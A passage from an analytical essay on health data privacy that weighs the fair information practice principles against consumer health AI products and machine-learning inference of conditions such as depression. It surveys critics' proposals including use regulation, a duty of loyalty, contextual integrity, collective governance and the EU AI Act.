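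The four-part version also has a weaker access requirement, since access need only be "reasonable", and it produces no "not met" ratings. OpenAI's statements about disclosure and security would also have earned full credit under the counting rules of the FTC's 2000 survey.

The OECD guidelines are more lenient about openness. They require an organization to disclose what kind of data it holds, the main purposes and who is in charge of them, but not every company that handles the data along the way. The guidelines are stricter about collection. A user chooses which accounts to connect and, in Apple Health, which categories of data. Hospital records are harder to divide. OpenAI warned on an earlier help page that an import could include anything in the record, so a user importing kidney tests could also import a decades-old note about an emotional disorder. Leaving such notes out would satisfy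 collection limitation, but it could also remove a detail that matters for a drug interaction, so the rule conflicts with data quality here.

The FTC can hold OpenAI accountable for breaking its promises, but OpenAI decides what those promises are. EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), which reproduces part of a Startup Fortune article, warned in July that the company could update its terms at any time. OpenAI updated them four months later. The article overstates the terms' reach by describing the data as governed "entirely" by them, since consumer protection law and state health privacy laws also apply.

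Under every version that has the relevant rule, security and reliability are rated "unknown", and any "met" rating for OpenAI is based only on the company's own statements.

### Five products in three months

ChatGPT Health was the first of five similar American products to launch in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare followed on January 11, Amazon's Health AI on January 22, Microsoft's Copilot Health on March 12 and Perplexity Health on March 19. Christakis compared the five products on 16 dimensions and judged them against a "sealed mode" he had proposed for sensitive conversations with any chatbot. It has six parts: no training, no advertising, separate personalization, strict limits on retention, minimal staff access, and encryption strong enough to restrict what the company can read.

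None of the five products had all six. His comparison predates the changes OpenAI made from July onward, which altered some of the results for ChatGPT Health.

| Dimension | The five products in early 2026 | ChatGPT Health in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | All promised not to train foundation models on health data | Promise limited to synced records |
| Separation from ordinary chats | All kept health conversations separate | Only for conversations and files from the earlier version |
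| Staff access | Vague or undocumented in four of the five | OpenAI says it may review content |
| Retention | Only Perplexity gave a period, and only in part | Synced data deleted within 30 days of disconnection; conversations kept until the user deletes them |
| Independent verification | None | None described in OpenAI's notice or help page |

Christakis also shows that a promise not to train foundation models on health data still allows other uses of the data. Foundation models are the large general models on which companies build their products. A company can keep health data out of them and still use it for product analysis, quality checks or aggregate research, or to train a smaller model, such as one that flags unsafe medical answers. Amazon says it trains on "abstracted patterns without directly identifying information". Under the 1973 principle, an assessor would ask about each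 of these uses separately, because a patient who wants a blood test explained has not agreed to any of them.

He is less convincing when he argues that people who have connected years of records will find it prohibitively hard to switch because no product can transfer those records to a competitor. The records come from the hospital, and the woman with kidney disease could connect the same hospital to another assistant. She would, however, lose the conversations, memories and corrections that have built up around her records.

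Another of his criticisms has become stronger. In early 2026 the special protections applied only inside the health products, so the far larger number of people who typed a symptom into an ordinary chat got the ordinary defaults. He suggested that companies first offer protected health conversations to everyone, including Europeans, and connect them to medical records later where the law allowed it. All five companies instead offered the two together and left Europe out. OpenAI has since narrowed the gap by reducing the special protections. A conversation that draws on hospital records now follows the same training setting as one that doesn't.

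Christakis asked whether the companies would keep their privacy promises once they needed to make money from these products. Amazon can direct users to its own clinics and pharmacy, Anthropic and Perplexity charge for the health features, and OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT. There is no public evidence that OpenAI made the November change to earn money, and its stated reason is better health answers. But an assessor who scored ChatGPT Health in March would probably have marked the third principle "met", based on the same kind of evidence its four rivals offered. Those rivals can rewrite their promises just as easily, so a good score for any of them needs a date and a new check of the notice.

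## Do the principles suit machine learning?

ChatGPT Health works mainly with records that hospitals have already written. Other machine learning systems produce health data about people who never supplied any. In 2018 Eichstaedt and colleagues studied 683 emergency patients who had agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. Their model used only posts written before any diagnosis of depression, and it distinguished patients with depression from the rest with a score of 0.69, where guessing would score 0.5.

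A hypothetical company sells a messaging app and a watch. It pays 50,000 volunteers to fill in a depression questionnaire and trains a model to predict their answers from their messages, sleep and heart rate. It then runs the model on all its other users. One of them is a warehouse worker on the night shift who has never seen a doctor about his mood or mentioned it to anyone. The model estimates a 70% chance that he is depressed. The company could suggest that he see a doctor, use the score to choose his advertisements, or sell it to his employer.

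### What the principles take for granted

The HEW committee wrote its principles for organizations that kept identifiable records, knew why they were collecting the data, and dealt with people who could look after their own interests. *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, a chapter of Ignacio Cofone's *The Privacy Fallacy*, describes a time when data passed between a few easily identified parties for discrete purposes, as when a bank asked for a client's Social Security number. That description is a little too simple, since the reservation clinic was already sorting people into risk groups, but most record-keeping probably fit it.

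If the company stores the score next to the worker's name, it has an ordinary record. The committee's definition of personal data covered inferences, so he could ask to see the score and dispute it. But the company could also calculate the score when he opens the app, use it to pick an advertisement, and discard it a second later, leaving nothing to show him when he asks. A chatbot may not need a score at all, because its replies can change in response to gloomy messages without anything in the system labeling him depressed. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* finds this problem in recent federal proposals, which cover inferred data but still treat harm as coming from identifiable pieces of information rather than from what a model can infer.

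The assumption about purpose holds up better. The volunteers knew the purpose from the start, but the worker wrote his messages to talk to friends and wore the watch to count his steps. He didn't expect anyone to use either to screen him for depression, so under the committee's test the company needs his consent.

The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may be able to detect depression even though its developer never planned for it to. Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, three scholars of technology policy, think it nearly impossible to limit the purposes of data used to train such models. But the people who use a model still have purposes, and the rule could apply to them. For example, a manager might paste the worker's messages into a chatbot and ask whether he seems depressed. Enforcing the rule against managers would be difficult because there are millions of them, compared with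 a few large developers.

The principles' weakest assumption is that people can act for themselves. The worker has to know about the score before he can object to it, and depression tends to sap the energy he would need to do so. Keeping his own messages out of the training data would not help, because the model learned from other people's messages, so he has to refuse to let the company score him.

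Even that refusal can suggest that he is depressed. Suppose his employer has 1,000 workers, 80 of whom are depressed, and offers a bonus to anyone who agrees to a score. If 20 of the depressed workers and 800 of the others agree, 180 people refuse, and 60 of them are depressed. Anyone who refuses then has a one-in-three chance of being depressed, compared with 8% in the whole workforce. The legal scholar Scott Peppet described this effect in 2011 and called it unraveling.

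### Data that nobody collected

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025) that inference has much the same effect as collection. A law that stops the company from asking the worker about his mental health achieves little if the company can work out the answer from his sleep data. The worker can't protect himself by being careful either, because he can't tell which details matter. The retailer Target, for example, identified pregnant customers partly from their purchases of unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls.

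*From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) uses the term "Blind Self" for information algorithms have about a person that the person doesn't know. Notice and consent can help people manage only what they know about themselves.

Inference can also get around older protections. The law keeps what a patient tells a doctor confidential so that people will speak freely. If a model can infer the same fact from a watch's data, an employer does not need the doctor's file. The worker loses his privacy if the inference is right, and may lose shifts because of an illness he does not have if it is wrong.

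Solove wants the law to treat inferred data like collected data. His claim that privacy laws mostly fail to do this is too sweeping for health data in 2026, because Washington's My Health My Data Act, the FTC's breach rule and the EU Court of Justice's reading of "data concerning health" cover inferences.

His stronger point is about the method behind a score. American credit law lets people correct mistakes in their files but gives them no say in how the scoring works. The worker could likewise correct his age but would have no way to object that the model treats his four a.m. messages as a symptom, when he sends them at that hour because he works nights.

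Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, two data ethics researchers, have proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" that would deal with this. An organization would have to justify a high-risk inference before making it. The company would have to explain why private messages are an acceptable basis for judging someone's mental health, and show that its method is accurate enough. The GDPR has no such right. The explanations it guarantees come after an automated decision, when the worker may already have lost his shifts. Solove supports the proposal but thinks it is far from enough, because people would still have to learn of each inference and challenge it.

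### Other people's data

In 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI had given 19 companies and academic groups access to images of thousands of prisoners' tattoos to help them develop tattoo-recognition software. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, bases a hypothetical case on this. A company trains such software on a photograph of a prisoner, Adam. The police then use the software to detain Ben as a suspected gang member because he has the same tattoo. Adam probably would have refused if he could, which would have protected Ben too.

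In Viljoen's next version of the example, Adam has left his gang and regrets joining it. He posts the picture on a website for tattoo enthusiasts and tags it as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. Nobody has wronged Adam, but the police still detain Ben.

She calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical, and the relation between Adam and Ben horizontal. Privacy law deals almost entirely with vertical relations, as do most proposals to reform it. She argues that the law therefore fails to address the main reason companies collect data, which is to learn how people resemble one another and apply what they learn to everyone with the same features.

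The depression model has the same structure. The 50,000 volunteers agreed, were paid and have no complaint. The worker bears the consequences, and consent rules for volunteers don't protect him. If 5% of the volunteers withdrew, the company could retrain the model on the other 47,500, and the worker's score would probably be much the same.

Viljoen's conclusion that individual rights cannot address these population-level effects goes somewhat too far. The 1973 principles would let Ben see and dispute the label in his own file, and would let the worker refuse to be scored. But the HEW committee itself expected that a person acting alone would have trouble winning a challenge to a statistical label. Neither man has any say in whether the software should exist, which is the decision that matters most to them.

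Viljoen wants more public control over which uses of population data go ahead, but she doesn't want to stop companies and governments from learning about populations. The relations between people's data that they learn from also allow public health officials to track a disease.

### How duties turned into procedures

Other critics focus on what legislators and regulators did with the principles. Cate (2006), in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, points out that the early versions combined procedures, such as consent and access, with duties, such as data quality, that bound an organization whatever the individual chose. In his view, later laws concentrated on the procedures. Companies focused on sending the right notice at the right time, and regulators focused on checking that they had.

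The app company could satisfy a regime like this by adding "we may derive wellbeing insights" to its policy, with a box to tick. Cate writes that the FTC's approach lets a notice contain virtually anything, however unfair. He doesn't think opt-in rules solve the problem. A large American financial institution told him it had no difficulty with European consent laws, because it printed the consent above the signature line on its account forms, so nobody could open an account without agreeing.

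He also argues that some useful systems would not work if people had a choice. A credit report has value only because borrowers cannot remove their unpaid debts from it. Medicine has similar cases, such as registries that would miss the sickest patients if they relied on consent.

Part of Cate's evidence is out of date. He complained that few enforcement actions alleged real harm to individuals. The FTC's recent health cases involve leaked diagnoses, and several of its orders prohibit a practice outright instead of requiring better notice.

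Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, is more sympathetic to the principles. He titled a 2017 article "The Inadequate, Invaluable Fair Information Practices", and in a short version for IAI News he describes control over personal data as essential to autonomy and dignity but scarce. People can make only so many decisions in a day, and a company that gives them too many is passing its risks on to them. He would save control for the decisions where it works best and hold companies responsible for the rest. The company could reasonably ask the worker whether it may look for signs of mental illness in his messages, but he shouldn't have to manage a separate setting for each sensor in the watch.

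Hartzog and Richards (2021) later made a more fundamental criticism in *The U.S. Urgently Needs a Comprehensive Privacy Law*, arguing that the principles assume processing data is always worthwhile. The company could publish a full account of its model, obtain consent, show people their scores, correct the mistakes and guard the data perfectly, and still be screening workers for depression on behalf of their employers. This is a fair objection to the 1973 report, which set no limit on what an organization could collect or why. It is less fair to the GDPR, under which the company would have to justify the processing first. But explicit consent can be enough even for health data, so a company with a persuasive consent form could do much of the same in Europe.

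### The case for the fuller versions

Defenders of the principles reply that Americans have mostly tried the FTC's shortened version. Cate's own history supports them. He shows how much the FTC left out and asks lawmakers to reclaim the original, broader concept. The two versions lead to very different results for the worker.

| Question | Four-part version | 1973 report |
|---|---|---|
| How does he learn of the score? | From the app's privacy policy | From a public notice listing the kinds of data and every type of use |
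| May the company score his messages? | Yes, unless he opts out | Only with his consent, because he would not have expected it |
| May it sell the score to his employer? | Yes, unless he opts out | Only with his consent |
| Can he dispute it? | He has a reasonable chance to correct his data | Yes, and if the company keeps the score it must attach his objection |
| Must the score be accurate? | No rule | Yes, enough for each intended use |

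The accuracy rule could allow a model's predictions to be used for one purpose but not another. Suppose a model flags 70% of the people who are depressed and 20% of those who aren't. Among 10,000 users, of whom 800 are depressed, it flags 560 people correctly and 1,840 by mistake, so fewer than one in four of the people it flags are depressed. That may be good enough for a message suggesting a visit to the doctor, but it is far too unreliable for an employer deciding who should drive a forklift.

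However, this protection weakens as models improve. If a later model were nearly always right, the fifth principle would no longer stop the employer from using it, even though the worker would lose more privacy.

Cofone also blames the principles' failure on the contract-law ideas that legislators built on, not on the principles themselves. The chief one is that people make informed and rational choices about their data. Instead, he would build on tort law, the law of compensation for harm. He says that every version of the principles aims to increase people's control, but this is not quite true of the 1973 version. Its duty to keep data reliable applies whatever the individual wants, and the committee explicitly rejected the idea that people should have sole control of their records.

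Defenders of the principles also argue that nobody has enforced them properly. In *The Hypocrisy of Data Governance*, Shafiq, Figueira and colleagues accuse technology companies of boasting to advertisers and customers about their control over data, then calling such control difficult or impossible when someone demands accountability. If the app company can show an advertisement to every user with a high depression score, it can also find the worker's score when he asks for it.

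But enforcement has been weak under the fuller versions as well. The GDPR gives regulators large powers, yet complaints about ChatGPT's false statements have taken years. Solove cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman's finding that companies often carry out their GDPR duties in a hollow, "symbolic" way. After fifty years, the problem seems to lie in the design. A system that relies heavily on complaints works badly when people can't see the harm, and a worker passed over for promotion will rarely learn that a score was the reason. The defenders are mostly right about the content of the fuller versions, but those versions still need effective enforcement.

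### A model that crosses the 1973 line

The HEW committee gave people weaker rights over statistical systems because those systems were not supposed to affect individuals. The depression model is built from statistics about 50,000 volunteers, but it is then used to make a judgment about an individual worker.

The company might argue that the whole project is statistical, since no single volunteer's answers determine anyone's score. The worker would then have no right to see or dispute the score. This can't be right, because his employer could use the score to make decisions about him. Treating the whole project as administrative would let the volunteers inspect and correct their questionnaires, but one corrected answer among 50,000 would hardly change the model.

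It makes more sense to apply the statistical rules to the training data and the administrative rules to each score. A worker can then see and contest his own score, but he can't contest the pattern in the model's parameters that links messages sent at night to illness.

The committee's provision for outside experts to reanalyze statistical data would help here. Experts with access to the volunteers' data and the model could compare day workers with night workers and find the mistake, which the worker could not do from his own file. Because the data includes the volunteers' private messages, the experts would need a secure setting like the one the European Health Data Space requires.

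The committee's rule against harming people who take part in research is harder to satisfy. Suppose one of the volunteers is depressed and her employer later buys her score from the company. The model would have given her almost the same score if she had stayed out of the study, so differential privacy wouldn't protect her. The harm resulted from the participation of all the volunteers together, and the committee's rule misses it because the rule applies to each participant separately. This is Viljoen's point about horizontal relations.

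The 1973 report therefore covers the score quite well but the model rather badly. Most proposed alternatives concern whether anyone should build such a model or how they may use it.

### Replacements and additions

| Approach | Suggesting a doctor | Choosing advertisements | Selling the score to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating uses | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps only with consent | Prohibited or tightly restricted |
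| Duty of loyalty | Allowed if it serves him | Prohibited if it exploits his mood | Prohibited |
| Contextual integrity | Unclear | Inappropriate | Inappropriate |
| Collective governance | A representative body decides | A representative body decides | A representative body decides |
| A ban on inferring mental illness outside health care | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Cate would regulate how organizations use data and let them collect it fairly freely. The law would prohibit uses that are always harmful, allow harmless ones, and require consent for some that people reasonably find intrusive. The idea was familiar by 2010, when MacCarthy opened a conference paper with a quotation in favor of it. This approach spares people many pointless decisions, and American law has used it since 1970, when the Fair Credit Reporting Act limited credit reports to a list of permitted purposes.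 The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations of employees and might already prevent the employer from using the score.

The approach depends heavily on what counts as harm. Cate limits it to damage to persons or property. Losing a job would presumably qualify, but the worker's humiliation if his colleagues found out might not, and the pilot in *FAA v. Cooper* lost his case because of the same gap. The company could also keep the scores for years, and thieves or prosecutors might obtain them. Most laws let the organization itself judge the risks of each use, which Solove criticizes as a conflict of interest.

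A duty of loyalty would require a company to act in its users' interests, much as a doctor or trustee must. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) sets out the proposal and acknowledges that people's relationships with Facebook or Google are quite different from those with their doctors. It also raises the question of whether the duty should bind every company that collects data or only the most powerful.

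Under a duty of loyalty, nobody would have to foresee every bad use of the data. If a company sold a worker's score to the employer, it would plainly be acting against the worker. But the duty would be uncertain, because judges would have to decide what serves a user's interests, and directors would also owe duties to shareholders. It would also protect only people who have a relationship with the company. If a manager pasted a worker's messages into a chatbot, the chatbot company would owe its loyalty to the manager.

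U.S. senators have proposed a federal duty since 2018, but Congress has not passed one. The EU's Data Governance Act contains a narrow version. Since 2023 it has required certain intermediaries that help people exercise their data rights to act in those people's best interest. Stanford HAI's *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024) recommends that governments support intermediaries of this kind, which could apply a person's preferences automatically. That would save the worker a lot of effort but give him no say over what the volunteers share.

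Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, judges the sharing of information by the norms of the setting in which people disclosed it. An assessor looks at who sends the data, who receives them, whom they concern, what kind of data they are, and on what terms they are shared. The worker wrote to his friends in confidence, so passing a conclusion drawn from those messages to his boss violates the norms of friendship, even if he ticked a consent box. His doctor would do nothing wrong by drawing the same conclusion from sleep data the worker had brought to an appointment.

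The theory fits most people's sense of what has gone wrong better than a rule about records does. But new technology often has no settled norms. It isn't obvious whether an app that comments on someone's mood is behaving like a friend, a clinic or an intruder, and a court would need some way to decide. Norms can also shift if companies ignore them for long enough.

California comes closest to adopting it. Under its privacy regulations, in force since 2023, a company's use of data is judged partly by what consumers reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company and the kind and source of the data. The HEW committee's earlier test, based on what the individual reasonably understood, was similar.

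Viljoen would let the people affected decide together. Germany's Works Constitution Act of 1972 already takes a similar approach. An employer whose staff have elected a works council needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor their behavior or performance, and a conciliation committee settles disputes. The warehouse worker's colleagues could refuse the depression score for everyone, so nobody would reveal anything by declining it.

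American Indian tribes have exercised collective control over health research. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood to Arizona State University researchers for what they understood to be a diabetes study. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and other subjects. The university paid $700,000 to settle the dispute in 2010. The Navajo Nation suspended genetic research on its territory in 2002, and many tribes now review studies through their own boards.

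Collective decisions take time and require a group that already has a way to make them. Users of an app, for example, have no works council. Majorities can also be careless about minorities. In the warehouse with 1,000 workers, the 920 who have little to fear from the score might vote for the bonus despite the risk to the other 80.

Some critics would restrict the data practices themselves. Solove and Hartzog (2024) want the law to control how data is collected and used, rather than leaving that to individuals. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, in *Against AI Half Measures*, call transparency, reducing bias, ethical principles and empowering people vital but insufficient, and urge lawmakers to set substantive limits. Schneier (2026), in *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era*, summarizes Solove's latest proposals, which include rigorous data minimization, liability for negligent design and for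 harmful algorithms, and review of new technologies by several groups with a stake in them.

Restrictions like these don't require the worker to know or do anything. Maryland's limits on collecting sensitive data and Utah's rules for mental health chatbots are existing examples. But a broad rule also blocks helpful uses. In 2017 Facebook began using software to find posts by people who might be suicidal, but left out the EU because of its privacy law. Nobody knows how many Europeans the software would have reached in time or wrongly reported.

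The EU's AI Act comes closest to a direct ban. Since February 2025, employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, detecting depression at work does not fall within the medical exception, but the ban does not cover conclusions drawn from the content of written text, because text is not biometric. A European employer therefore could not use the worker's heart rate to judge whether he was depressed. If it used the wording of his messages, the worker would have to rely on the GDPR for protection.
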